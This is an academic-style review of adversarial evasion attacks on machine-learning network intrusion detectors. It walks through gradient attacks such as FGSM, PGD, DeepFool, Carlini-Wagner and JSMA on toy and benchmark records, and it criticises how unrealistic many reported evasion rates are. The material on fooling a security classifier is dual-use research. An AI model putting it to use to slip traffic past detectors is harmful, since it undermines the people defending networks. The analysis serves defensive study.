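# Adversarial attacks on intrusion classifiers trained on NSL-KDD, CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15

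## How traffic becomes a feature vector, and what it means to evade a classifier

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic and raises an alert when it finds signs of an attack. Traditional systems compare traffic with signatures, which are patterns that experts have drawn from known attacks. Since the late 1990s, researchers have also trained classifiers on labelled records of past connections to tell malicious traffic from benign. As with image classifiers, an adversary can often change the label these classifiers assign by making a small, well-chosen change to the input.

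Most studies of this weakness in intrusion detection use only stored data. Researchers take a public dataset in which each row describes one connection, train a classifier on it, and alter the numbers in the malicious rows with an algorithm borrowed from image recognition. Many papers report that the classifier then labels most or all of the altered rows as benign. The risk this implies for a real network depends on what the numbers in a row represent.

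### From packets to a list of numbers

On the morning of 6 July 2017, a computer in a Canadian test laboratory was trying passwords on a web server's login page. One of its connections is recorded as a row in the dataset CIC-IDS2017, and *CIC IDS2017*, a catalogue entry by the German cyber-defence research group FKIE-CAD, reproduces that row. Each machine sent the other seven packets in about 5.2 seconds. The attacker's packets carried 1,022 bytes of data and the server's carried 2,321.

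A program called CICFlowMeter turned the packets into the row. According to *Network Intrusion Detection* (Rosay, Cheval and colleagues, 2022), it groups packets that share the same two addresses, two port numbers and protocol, and labels the first packet's direction "forward". It closes the group when a packet arrives with the FIN flag, which signals that one side has finished sending, or when 120 seconds have passed. It then computes the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of packet lengths and of the gaps between packets, along with flag counts and rates per second.

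Most of these values come from simple arithmetic on the same few packets. In the password-guessing connection, 1,022 bytes over seven packets give a mean forward packet length of 146 bytes. Adding the server's bytes and dividing by the duration gives 644.7 bytes per second. The result is a flow record, a single row that describes one connection by summary values such as duration, bytes sent and protocol. It includes none of the packets' contents, such as the passwords.

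The dataset also comes in a version for machine learning, which omits the addresses, the source port, the protocol number and the time of day. A classifier given the addresses could memorise the attacker's. The 78 numbers left for this connection begin with the destination port (80, for web traffic) and the duration in microseconds (5,185,118). The connection is labelled "Web Attack – Brute Force", but many evasion experiments merge all attack labels into one class, "malicious".

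Two more steps usually come before training. The first is min-max scaling, which squeezes every column into the range from 0 to 1:

scaled value = (value − column minimum) / (column maximum − column minimum)

Without scaling, a column that runs into the millions would swamp one that only holds 0 or 1. But the same change in scaled units can represent very different amounts in the original columns. Hugging Face's *NSL KDD* page, a public copy of the oldest of the three datasets, lists a range of 0 to 511 for `count` (recent connections to the same host) and 0 to 1.38 billion for `src_bytes` (bytes sent by the source). An ordinary web request of 281 bytes therefore becomes about 0.0000002. Attack papers state the most an algorithm may change any one feature in scaled units, a limit called the perturbation budget, or epsilon. A budget of 0.1 allows a change of 51 connections in `count` and 138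 million bytes in `src_bytes`.

The second step converts columns of words into numbers, which a neural network needs. One-hot encoding gives each possible value its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest, so TCP becomes (1, 0, 0). Numbering the protocols 1, 2 and 3 instead would imply that UDP lies halfway between TCP and ICMP. NSL-KDD has three word columns: protocol with 3 values, service with 70 and connection status with 11. These become 84 columns, which brings the total to 122 with the 38 numeric ones. Some papers drop a constant column or two, so the input size is usually about 120. UNSW-NB15 has a far more varied protocol column and grows to about 196 columns. CIC-IDS2017 hardly grows because its machine-learning files contain only numbers, and even the port is treated as a quantity, so port 443 counts as larger than port 80.

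The result is the feature vector, the list of numbers that the classifier receives. A typical neural network converts it into scores for "malicious" and "benign" and outputs the label with the higher score.

### The three datasets

NSL-KDD has the longest history of the three datasets. In 1998 MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran an evaluation of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to the UCI KDD Archive's *Intrusion Detector Learning*, the laboratory ran multiple attacks against a network that imitated a US Air Force base and recorded nine weeks of traffic. The KDD Cup, a 1999 data-mining contest, used a version of that traffic already processed into connection records. *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, 2009) reported that 78% of the contest's training records and 75% of its test records were duplicates. It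 also reported that 21 classifiers trained on samples of the data all correctly labelled the same 87% or so of the test records, which made it hard to tell good methods from mediocre ones.

NSL-KDD removes the duplicates and samples the remaining records so that easy ones are rarer. Records that all 21 classifiers had labelled correctly make up about 47% of the new test set. NSL-KDD keeps the contest's separation between training and test traffic, and its test set includes 14 attack types that never occur in training. A detector trained on NSL-KDD therefore tends to miss a fair share of the test attacks even without adversarial perturbation.

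Some of NSL-KDD's 41 features describe the connection itself, such as `duration` and `src_bytes`, while others describe the connections around it. FKIE-CAD reproduces a record of a "neptune" attack, which floods a server with requests to open connections that it never completes. The record shows a duration of zero and no data in either direction. The signs of an attack are the 138 connections to the same host within two seconds and the `serror_rate` of 1.00, which means that every one of them failed at the opening step.

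Another group of features describes what happens inside the session. `logged_in` records whether a login succeeded, and `num_root` counts accesses with administrator ("root") privileges. Unlike flow features, these have to be extracted from the session's content, and an attacker who wants to change `num_root` has to act differently on the victim's machine. NSL-KDD also comes without packets (IEEE's *NSL-KDD* page describes it as a classification benchmark, not a packet capture), so a researcher who alters one of its rows has no matching traffic to alter.

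CIC-IDS2017 and NSL-KDD both come from the University of New Brunswick and share an author, Ali Ghorbani. In *Toward Generating a New Intrusion Detection Dataset and Intrusion Traffic Characterization*, Sharafaldin, Habibi Lashkari and Ghorbani (2018) built a small office network of servers and PCs and a separate network to attack it from. They modelled the behaviour of 25 users across web, file-transfer, remote-login and email protocols, and used a program to reproduce it as benign traffic. The dataset covers five days in July 2017, with no attacks on Monday and publicly available attack tools run at fixed times on the other four days. They labelled the flows using this attack schedule.

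The column names, such as `Flow Duration`, `Fwd Packet Length Mean` and `Flow IAT Std` (the spread of the gaps between packets), come from CICFlowMeter, which computed the features. The extraction contained errors, but other researchers can redo it because the original packets are also available. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* page does not specify a training/test split. Researchers make their own, commonly at random, which puts flows from the same attack, launched with the same tool in the same hour, in both sets. In the dataset creators' own tests, a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, reached an average recall of 0.97.

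UNSW-NB15 is a 2015 dataset by Nour Moustafa and Jill Slay. According to the University of New South Wales (UNSW), a commercial traffic generator, IXIA PerfectStorm, produced both the normal and the malicious traffic. Two open-source traffic analysers, Argus and Bro, then extracted features, along with twelve algorithms that the dataset's creators wrote. FKIE-CAD's *UNSW-NB15* entry describes two runs, with one attack per second for 16 hours in the first and ten per second for 15 hours in the second.

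One exploit record in that entry describes a 0.19-second connection to a web server. The attacker sent 13,304 bytes (`sbytes`) in 18 packets (`spkts`) and received 268 bytes (`dbytes`) in 6 packets (`dpkts`). Other columns hold the protocol, the connection's final state and the packets' time-to-live value (`sttl`), a counter in each packet that every router along the way reduces by one. Most papers use a training and test partition supplied by the dataset's makers, which contains about a tenth of the full data.

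| | NSL-KDD | CIC-IDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic recorded | 1998 | 2017 | 2015 |
| Records | 148,517 | 2,830,743 | 2,540,044 |
| Features | 41 | 84 (78 in the machine-learning files) | 47, plus two label columns |
| Attack classes | 4 families, 38 types | 14 | 9 |
| Training / test records | 125,973 / 22,544 | no fixed split | 175,341 / 82,332 |
| Source of the figures | Tavallaee and colleagues | Rosay and colleagues | UNSW |

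None of the three datasets contains traffic from a working organisation. Real traffic exposes the people who produce it, so few owners will share it, and those who do usually remove much of what a detector would need. Someone also has to decide which connections in real traffic were attacks, whereas a laboratory already knows because it launched the attacks itself.

These datasets became the standard test beds largely because they are free, labelled, and available as tables that a machine-learning library can load directly. NSL-KDD is also small enough to use whole, which its makers said would help keep results from different papers comparable. Researchers have kept using the same datasets because a new attack is easiest to compare with earlier ones on the same data. NSL-KDD's makers cautioned that it "may not be a perfect representative of existing real networks". Their university, UNB,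 now lists the dataset as unavailable, though copies circulate elsewhere. FKIE-CAD recommends using it "with reservations, if at all".

### Evading the classifier

Computer scientists discovered in 2013 that tiny, calculated changes to a picture could make an image classifier misread it. Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that researchers designed such attacks for continuous data like images and only afterwards asked whether they would threaten structured data like network traffic. Intrusion researchers began testing this in 2017, because intrusion detectors, unlike most image classifiers, have opponents by definition. The attacks were easy to transfer because a scaled flow record is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and neural networks receive greyscale images in the same form. An attack program written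 for pictures will therefore run on a flow record, even though flow features depend on one another in ways that pixels don't. Mean packet length, for example, depends on byte count.

All the attacks considered here are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes only the input to a classifier that has already been trained. Poisoning attacks, by contrast, corrupt the training data. The change that an attack algorithm makes to a feature vector is called the perturbation. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) classifies evasion attacks by what the attacker knows about the target and by where the change happens.

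In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target model, including its weights. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's error would rise or fall with a small change in each input. For the neptune record, the gradient might show that lowering `count` does more than any other single edit to make the record look benign. Because the attacker doesn't have to guess which edits will work, white-box results are usually among the strongest a paper reports.

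An attacker without that knowledge can train a substitute, or surrogate, model on similar data and attack it instead. If the perturbed records also fool the target, the attack has transferred. Merzouk (2024), in *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*, tested this on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15 by computing perturbations against a detector trained with one learning algorithm and feeding the altered records to detectors trained with others. Attacks transfer, to the extent they do, because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

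A query attack needs no surrogate because it relies on the detector's responses. Suppose an attacker submits a record and the detector returns a malicious score of 0.93. The attacker lengthens the duration a little, resubmits the record and gets 0.88, so keeps lengthening it. If the detector returns only a label, the attacker has to find the boundary by watching for the label to flip, which generally takes many more attempts. Some attackers use the responses to train a surrogate, so query and transfer attacks overlap.

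It matters just as much whether an attack changes the feature vector or the traffic. A feature-space attack edits the feature vector directly, without sending any traffic. A traffic-space attack, which many papers call a problem-space attack, changes the packets, and the feature extractor then computes the features from them. elShehaby and Matrawy illustrate the difference with an attacker who enlarges one packet to raise the maximum packet length.

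The longest forward packet in the password-guessing connection carried 372 bytes. If an attacker pads that packet with 100 more bytes, the maximum rises to 472, the forward total from 1,022 to 1,122 bytes, and the mean from 146 to about 160. If the timing stays the same, the rate also rises from 645 to 664 bytes per second, and several other columns change. An attacker working in feature space can raise the maximum and leave every other value unchanged. The classifier will still label the edited row, but no connection could have produced it, because padding a packet also increases the total. A perturbed record is valid only if all its values could come from one real connection, and standard image attacks don't check for this.

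### Detection rate and evasion rate

The basic measure of a detector in this literature is its detection rate, which other fields call recall:

detection rate = malicious records labelled malicious / all malicious records

It leaves out false alarms. A detector that labels everything malicious has a perfect detection rate and is useless, so papers normally report a second figure such as precision, the share of alerts that are correct. The matching measure for an attack is the evasion rate, which many papers call the attack success rate:

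evasion rate = perturbed malicious records labelled benign / all perturbed malicious records

Suppose a detector catches 900 of the 1,000 malicious records in a test set. An attack algorithm perturbs all 1,000, and the detector now catches 200. The detection rate has dropped from 90% to 20%, and the evasion rate is 80%. But the detector already missed 100 records before the attack, and papers differ on whether to count those toward the evasion rate.

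## How the gradient attacks work on a flow record

Intrusion-detection researchers have taken most of their perturbations from six attacks on image classifiers: FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner. All six are white-box attacks that start from how much the classifier's output would change if each input changed slightly. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) breaks attacks of this kind into shared parts and treats the Jacobian, a table of the slopes of each output with respect to each input, as central to all of them. The attacks differ in how they turn these slopes into a perturbation and how they measure its size.

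*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists three widely used measures of a perturbation's size. A perturbation can be small on one measure and large on another. The L∞ distance, which a perturbation budget limits, is the largest change to any one feature. The L2, or Euclidean, distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 distance is the number of features that change, regardless of how much.

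### A detector with four features

A toy detector makes the differences easy to see. It uses four NSL-KDD features in scaled units, with invented weights, and labels a record malicious if z is above 0:

z = −4(src_bytes) + 2(count) + 3(serror_rate) − 2(logged_in) − 2.9

Many recent connections to the same host and many failed connection attempts raise z, while data sent and a successful login lower it. The record under attack is (0, 0.5, 0.9, 0), which looks like part of a flood: no data, half the maximum number of connections, 90% of them failed, and no login. Its z is 1.0 + 2.7 − 2.9 = 0.8, so the detector labels it malicious. An attack succeeds if it brings z below 0.

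A linear detector's slopes are its weights, so they are the same for every record. A neural network's slopes vary from record to record, so most of the attacks repeat their calculation several times.

### FGSM, BIM and PGD: a limit on the largest change

Training a neural network involves computing the gradient of a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low score, and then adjusting the weights to lower it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this procedure around. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss:

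x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here x is the record, y its true label, J the loss and ∇J the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. The sign function reduces each component of the gradient to +1 or −1, so every feature moves by the full budget ε in the direction that increases the loss.

Suppose the toy detector converts z into a probability with the logistic function, so that 0.8 becomes a 69% probability of "malicious". The gradient of the standard loss is then (1.24, −0.62, −0.93, 0.62), and its signs are (+, −, −, +). With ε = 0.1, the record becomes (0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 0.1). The new score is −0.4 + 0.8 + 2.4 − 0.2 − 2.9 = −0.3, so the detector classifies the record as benign.

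FGSM can ignore the sizes of the slopes because, when the only limit is on the change to each feature separately, the attacker loses nothing by changing every feature by the full amount allowed. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that for a linear classifier, FGSM finds exactly the most damaging perturbation within the budget. The direction of each change still matters. There are 16 ways to move this record's four features up or down by 0.1, and only the one that FGSM picks takes the record across the boundary.

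The damage also grows with the number of features. Goodfellow and colleagues show that changing each of n features by ε can shift a linear score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. In the toy detector that is 0.1 × 2.75 × 4 = 1.1. With weights of the same average size and 784 features, the number of pixels in a 28-by-28 image, an ε of only 0.0005 would produce about the same shift. An encoded NSL-KDD record has about 120 columns, so, other things being equal, an attack on it needs a larger change in each feature than an attack on the image.

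On tabular data, FGSM changes nearly every column, including the one-hot ones. A TCP connection, encoded as (1, 0, 0), can become (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), or nine-tenths TCP with a tenth each of UDP and ICMP. Features can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attack programs, lists clipping to the valid range as an option for FGSM. Clipping would change a login value of −0.1 back to 0 but leave the mixed protocol values unchanged, because 0.9 and 0.1 are within range.

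Researchers disagree about how well the linear picture applies to neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks built from many linear pieces. If the argument held strictly, an image and its FGSM version would lie on the same piece, but they lay on different ones, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. Carlini and Wagner, however, measured a network's raw score along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, since a line with many slight bends may still be nearly straight. A single FGSM step is therefore a good guess at what will fool a neural network, but it can fail.

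The basic iterative method (BIM) corrects some of the misses by taking several small steps of size α:

next x = clip(x + α · sign(∇J(x, y)))

The clip function keeps every feature within ε of its original value. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.02, each step lowers the toy detector's score by 0.22, from 0.8 to 0.58, 0.36, 0.14 and then −0.08. After four steps the record is (0.08, 0.42, 0.82, 0.08), and the detector classifies it as benign. A fifth BIM step would produce the same record as FGSM, because the slopes of a linear detector never change.

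In a neural network, the slope changes as the input changes. Suppose extra bytes lower the score until `src_bytes` reaches 0.05 and raise it after that. FGSM computes the slope once, at 0, and raises `src_bytes` to 0.1. BIM recomputes the slope at every step and reverses direction near 0.05.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) runs the same loop, usually from a random starting point within the budget. "Projection" is the step that pulls the record back within the budget. Abou Khamis and Matrawy (2020), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Training on Different Types of Neural Networks*, ran both attacks against detectors trained on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15 and found them about equally effective in most cases, as expected for two versions of the same procedure.

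### DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner: the shortest distance to the boundary

FGSM uses its whole perturbation budget, ε, even when a smaller change would flip the label. In the toy example, an ε of 0.073 would have been enough. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) tries to find the smallest perturbation, by Euclidean distance, that changes the label.

For a linear classifier the answer is a matter of school geometry. The boundary z = 0 is a flat surface, and the shortest way to it is a perpendicular line:

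r = −(z / ‖w‖²) · w

Here r is the perturbation, w is the list of weights, and ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares. In the toy detector that sum is 16 + 4 + 9 + 4 = 33, so r is −0.8/33 times the weights, or about (0.097, −0.048, −0.073, 0.048). Its length is 0.8/√33 = 0.139, compared with 0.2 for the FGSM perturbation. DeepFool still changes all four features, but in proportion to their weights, so `src_bytes` moves twice as far as `count`.

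With a neural network, DeepFool approximates the classifier as linear around the current record, moves the record to where that approximation crosses zero, and repeats until the label changes. Because this tends to land on the boundary itself, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues enlarge the final perturbation by 2%. They don't guarantee that it is the smallest possible. In their image experiments, DeepFool's perturbations were on average about a fifth the size of FGSM's, or less, but took several times as long to compute.

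DeepFool has no epsilon to limit how far it can move a record. It keeps changing the record until the label changes or it reaches its maximum number of iterations, so a high evasion rate is to be expected, and the useful measure is how far the records had to move. Its evasion rate is therefore not directly comparable to that of FGSM at ε = 0.1, where the size of the change is limited.

Carlini and Wagner also looked for short distances, but by numerical optimisation. They built their attack to break a defence that had cut the success of earlier attacks on image classifiers from 95% to 0.5%, and it succeeded on every image. The main version minimises a sum of two terms:

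‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the squared length of the perturbation δ. The second is a penalty for failing to change the label. In the two-class case, f is the raw score for "malicious" minus the raw score for "benign", set to zero once the record crosses the boundary. The constant c sets the penalty's weight relative to the first term.

If c is too small, the attack stops before it reaches the decision boundary. With c = 0.02, the minimum for the toy record is at (0.04, 0.48, 0.87, 0.02), where z is still 0.47. Once c reaches about 0.05, the minimum lies on the boundary, at DeepFool's distance of 0.139. Carlini and Wagner find a suitable c by trying 20 values in a binary search, with 10,000 optimisation steps for each. One input can therefore require up to 200,000 gradient calculations, compared with one for FGSM.

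Unlike the others, this attack has a confidence parameter, κ, which sets how far into the benign region the perturbed record must end up. With κ = 0.5, the toy record must reach z = −0.5, and the shortest perturbation grows from 0.139 to 0.226. An attacker may accept the larger perturbation if the record also has to evade a second model with a different boundary.

The Carlini-Wagner attack keeps every feature between 0 and 1 by writing it as (tanh(v) + 1)/2 and optimising v. The tanh curve is almost flat at its ends, so features that start at exactly 0 or 1 may hardly move in a search with few steps. After one-hot encoding, most of an NSL-KDD record consists of zeros and ones, so a Carlini-Wagner attack with a small step limit can behave quite differently from the original.

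The attack has two other versions. The L∞ version penalises only changes above a threshold, which it lowers as the search goes on. The L0 version runs the main attack, finds the feature that contributed least, freezes it at its original value and runs the attack again, until too few features remain to change the label.

### JSMA: as few features as possible

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) takes the opposite route and adds features one or two at a time. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, describe a loop with three steps:

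1. Compute the Jacobian for the current record.
2. Give each feature a saliency score. The score is zero unless raising the feature would raise the target class and lower the other classes combined. Otherwise it is the product of the two slopes, ignoring the minus sign.
3. Change the feature with the highest score by a fixed amount, θ, and start again.

The loop ends when the label changes or when the number of altered features reaches a limit.

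In a detector with two classes, the probabilities of "malicious" and "benign" add up to 1, so their slopes are exact opposites and any nonzero saliency score is the square of the slope. For the toy record, `src_bytes` scores 0.73 and `logged_in` scores 0.18. The other two features score zero because raising them would make the record look more malicious. JSMA therefore picks `src_bytes`. With θ = 0.1, the first step lowers z from 0.8 to 0.4 and the second lowers it to 0, which is the decision boundary. Raising `src_bytes` just above 0.2 puts the record on the benign side, with the other three features unchanged.

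The attack changes as few features as possible, but it changes each one by a large amount. On handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues succeeded 97% of the time while altering 4% of the pixels, about 32 of 784. They raised each of those pixels by the full range, from blank to ink.

The original JSMA either increases features or decreases them, depending on the sign of θ. *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) uses a version that chooses the direction for each feature and avoids some impossible combinations of values. Against a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, this version changed an average of about four of the 123 inputs. It nearly always set the service to IRC, a chat protocol, and raised `num_access_files`, which counts operations on access-control files. Records with those values are overwhelmingly benign in the dataset,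 so the attack in effect exploited a shortcut that the classifier had learned from the data.

Sheatsley and colleagues consider the number of features changed the most sensible measure for network traffic, since a real attacker controls only some features. The argument is reasonable, but an attack that changes few features can still change them by a large amount.

### What a scaled change means in bytes and connections

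Undoing the min-max scaling shows what each attack would require of the attacker. With `src_bytes` running to 1.38 billion and `count` to 511, the toy record and its altered versions are:

| | src_bytes | count | serror_rate | logged_in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 0 | 256 | 0.90 | 0 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 138 million | 204 | 0.80 | 0.1 |
| DeepFool | 134 million | 231 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
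| One feature, as in JSMA | 276 million | 256 | 0.90 | 0 |

The changes to `count` and `serror_rate` are modest, and an attacker might approximate them by flooding more slowly. The change to `src_bytes` is far larger. A connection that sent nothing now has to send 138 million bytes. Among the hundred or so records that Hugging Face displays, the largest value of `src_bytes` is 3,065, so FGSM's step is about 45,000 times that.

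A `logged_in` value of 0.1 has no meaning, because a login either succeeds or fails. The classifier still multiplies the value by the feature's weight and adds the result to the score for "benign".

The evasion depends on `src_bytes` and `logged_in`. If the attacker can send only a few thousand extra bytes, `src_bytes` stays at practically zero in scaled units. FGSM's other three changes then leave z at 0.1, so the classifier still labels the record malicious. If `logged_in` also goes back to 0, z rises to 0.3. DeepFool's record is more fragile because DeepFool stops at the decision boundary. Rounding its `logged_in` value down to 0 makes the classifier label it malicious again, even with the 134 million bytes in place.

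Images also need rounding, since a pixel in a standard image file takes one of 256 whole-number values. Carlini and Wagner round their results and, where this undoes the attack, repair them with a short search. They note that rounding rarely affects whether FGSM succeeds at ε = 0.1. Neighbouring pixel values differ by only 1/255 of the range, whereas the two values of `logged_in` differ by the entire range.

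The huge byte counts come from how min-max scaling treats extreme values. A few enormous transfers set the top of the scale, so all ordinary connections fall within a tiny range near the bottom. The *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) lists this effect among the drawbacks of scaling. It also occurs outside the 1998 dataset. In *What's Normal?* (2023), Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, measured about 742,000 TCP connections in network logs. The median connection carried 1,275 bytes in both directions combined, and the largest carried 829 million. On a min-max scale for that traffic, a budget of 0.1 would be about 65,000 times the data in the median connection.

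Some detectors take the logarithm of a feature before scaling it, which spreads out the small values. On a logarithmic version of NSL-KDD's `src_bytes`, a change of 0.1 would take an ordinary 281-byte web request to about 2,300 bytes, which an attacker could easily send. But min-max scaling is still used, for instance in *BGA* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious encrypted traffic. The same epsilon can therefore require very different changes from the attacker in two papers that use the same dataset.

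Other NSL-KDD columns give equally odd results. `duration` is in seconds, according to the KDD Cup feature description that OpenML reproduces. It runs to about 42,900, so a budget of 0.1 allows a connection to last about 72 minutes longer. The same budget allows about 750 more administrator accesses in `num_root` and half a failed login in `num_failed_logins`, which runs from 0 to 5.

A small epsilon was justified in image recognition because a person can look at the altered picture and confirm that it still shows the same thing, so the classifier must be wrong. In Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example, ε = 0.007 changes each pixel of a photograph by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image can record. They used a far larger budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, but argued that each pixel there amounts to "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the result. Applied to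 `src_bytes`, even the 0.007 that is imperceptible in a photograph is a change of 9.7 million bytes.

Sheatsley and colleagues call perturbation budgets of this kind inappropriate for network data because they stand in for human perception, and people don't inspect flow records by eye as they do images. Roshan, Zafar and Ul Haque (2023) make a similar point in *Untargeted White-box Adversarial Attack with Heuristic Defence Methods* but still run FGSM, JSMA, PGD and Carlini-Wagner on CIC-IDS2017. An altered record also keeps the "malicious" label from the original row, so the evasion rate counts a "benign" prediction as a mistake. Anyone can check whether an altered image still matches its label, but this can't be done for a flood record that has gained 138 million bytes and a tenth of a login, because it no longer describes an actual connection.

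### Why decision trees and random forests need other attacks

All of these methods need a nonzero gradient, and a decision tree doesn't have one. A tree classifies a record by a series of threshold tests. Suppose one labels a record malicious if `serror_rate` is above 0.5 and `count` is above 0.2. The toy record has values of 0.9 and 0.5, so a small change to either feature doesn't change the label. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it doesn't exist. FGSM would multiply its budget by zero and return the record unchanged, JSMA would give every feature a saliency score of zero, and DeepFool would divide by zero.

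A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, so its score changes in smaller steps than a single tree's, but the gradient is still zero between steps. Papernot and colleagues therefore limit JSMA to networks with differentiable components, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define DeepFool for differentiable classifiers. This restriction matters little in image recognition, where neural networks dominate, but it matters more in intrusion detection, where tree-based classifiers are common and do well on these datasets.

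A tree can be fooled even though it has no gradient. In the example, lowering `count` from 256 connections to about 102, just under 0.2 when scaled, is enough to change the label. An attacker who can see the tree only has to follow its branches to the nearest benign leaf. With a forest, the attacker has to make a majority of the trees classify the same record as benign, which requires searching through combinations of thresholds.

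Most intrusion papers don't attempt that search. They compute the perturbation on a neural network and test it on the tree, as Sheatsley and colleagues do, or they use query attacks such as ZOO, Boundary and HopSkipJump. Many papers list the resulting evasion rates for the neural network and the random forest in one table. The network's rate comes from a perturbation made for that network, but the forest's may come from one made for a different model, so a lower rate for the forest is weak evidence that it is more robust.

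## White-box experiments and their evasion rates

In nearly all white-box experiments on intrusion data, researchers train a neural network, measure how well it labels the test records, use its gradients to perturb those records, and measure again. The network does not change between the two measurements, so any fall in performance comes from the perturbation.

The size of the fall indicates how sensitive the model is to its inputs. A successful attack proves that the model mislabels some feature vector close to that of a recorded attack. It doesn't prove that a real connection could produce that vector, or that an intruder who lacks the model's weights could find it. A failed attack proves less, because another algorithm might have found a vector that this one missed.

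Many papers report accuracy instead of an evasion rate. Accuracy is the share of all test records, benign and malicious, that the classifier labels correctly. If half the test records are benign and the attack gets every malicious one through, accuracy falls only to 50%. It can fall further if the researchers also perturb benign records so that the classifier flags them as attacks, but those errors don't let any malicious traffic through.

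### The first experiments, 2018 to 2020

In *Intrusion detection systems vulnerability on adversarial examples*, Warzyński and Kołaczek (2018) used FGSM to attack a neural network trained on NSL-KDD. The network reportedly then labelled every malicious record as normal. The paper gives no perturbation budget, however, so the 100% evasion rate could come from a fragile detector or from a very large perturbation. Against the toy detector described earlier, for example, FGSM makes the detector miss the flood record at any ε above 0.073 and fails at any smaller value.

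In the same year Wang (2018), in *Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection With Adversaries*, compared several attacks on NSL-KDD. The target was a multilayer perceptron, a plain network in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Haroon (2022), in *Adversarial Training Against Adversarial Attacks for Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, lists the accuracy that remained after each attack:

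- 40.8% after untargeted FGSM, which makes the correct label less likely
- 41.0% after DeepFool
- 50.7% after targeted FGSM, which makes one chosen label more likely
- 52.4% after JSMA
- 64.8% after Carlini-Wagner

Wang concluded that Carlini-Wagner was the least damaging of the attacks. This is strange because the attack has no limit on distance and should eventually change almost any label. An accuracy of 65% suggests that the search stopped early or could hardly move the features that start at exactly 0 or 1, so it is weak evidence that the detector resisted the attack.

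Wang also examined which features each attack relied on. Roshan and colleagues summarise the argument that the features an attack alters most often contribute most to the detector's vulnerability, and that administrators should therefore protect them first. This argument works for JSMA, which selects the features it alters, but is of little use for FGSM, which alters nearly all of them.

Abou Khamis and Matrawy widened the comparison to three types of network. Besides a plain network, they trained a convolutional one, which applies small filters to groups of neighbouring inputs, and a recurrent one, which reads its inputs in sequence. With two datasets, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, this made six detectors. Each used only five features. (The paper lists `dbytes`, a UNSW-NB15 column, under NSL-KDD and `same_srv_rate`, an NSL-KDD column, under UNSW-NB15, so the two headings are probably swapped.)

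All six detectors had an accuracy of 96% or 97% before the attacks. This is high for NSL-KDD, apparently because the test records came from the dataset's training file and not from its official test set, which includes attack types that are not in the training file. The detectors' training and test records add up to 125,973, exactly the size of the training file.

Five attacks then lowered the accuracy of every detector by very different amounts. On UNSW-NB15, BIM and PGD cut the convolutional network's accuracy by almost half. DeepFool cut the recurrent network's accuracy by almost 85%, while the other four attacks cut it by about half. On NSL-KDD, Carlini-Wagner cut the recurrent network's accuracy by 90% and was the strongest attack overall, but it was among the weakest on UNSW-NB15.

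A ranking of attacks that reverses with the dataset is a poor general guide to their strength. Abou Khamis and Matrawy describe their perturbations as "high" but don't give epsilon, the perturbation budget. This omission matters even more here than in most studies, because an attack on five features generally has to change each one more than an attack on 120 does.

### Baselines from 2023 to 2026

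Many of the later papers propose a defence, most often adversarial training, in which the network also learns from perturbed records with their correct labels. They use the attack on the undefended network as the baseline. This gives researchers a reason to choose a perturbation budget at which the undefended network fails, because otherwise the defence would have no errors to correct.

Roshan, Zafar and Ul Haque (2023), in *A Novel Deep Learning based Model to Defend Network Intrusion Detection System*, trained a small network, with hidden layers of 50, 30 and 10 units, on part of CIC-IDS2017. Its accuracy was 98.5% on unaltered records and fell to 58.0% under FGSM, 56.8% under PGD, 61.7% under Carlini-Wagner and 66.6% under JSMA. They reported no perturbation budgets. As in Wang's experiment, Carlini-Wagner's settings may explain why it lowered accuracy less than FGSM did.

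Testing several perturbation budgets shows how quickly performance falls. In *Evaluating Network Intrusion Detection Models for Enterprise Security*, Heydari and Nyarko (2025) ran PGD for 150 steps against detectors trained on UNSW-NB15, letting each feature change by up to 1%, 5%, 10% or 15% of its range. These budgets correspond to epsilons of 0.01 to 0.15 under min-max scaling. The neural network's accuracy fell from 79% to 50% at the smallest budget, then to 48% at the second and 47% at the two largest.

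Heydari and Nyarko argue that tying the budget to each feature's range keeps the altered records plausible, but even a 1% budget lets `src_bytes` in NSL-KDD change by 13.8 million bytes.

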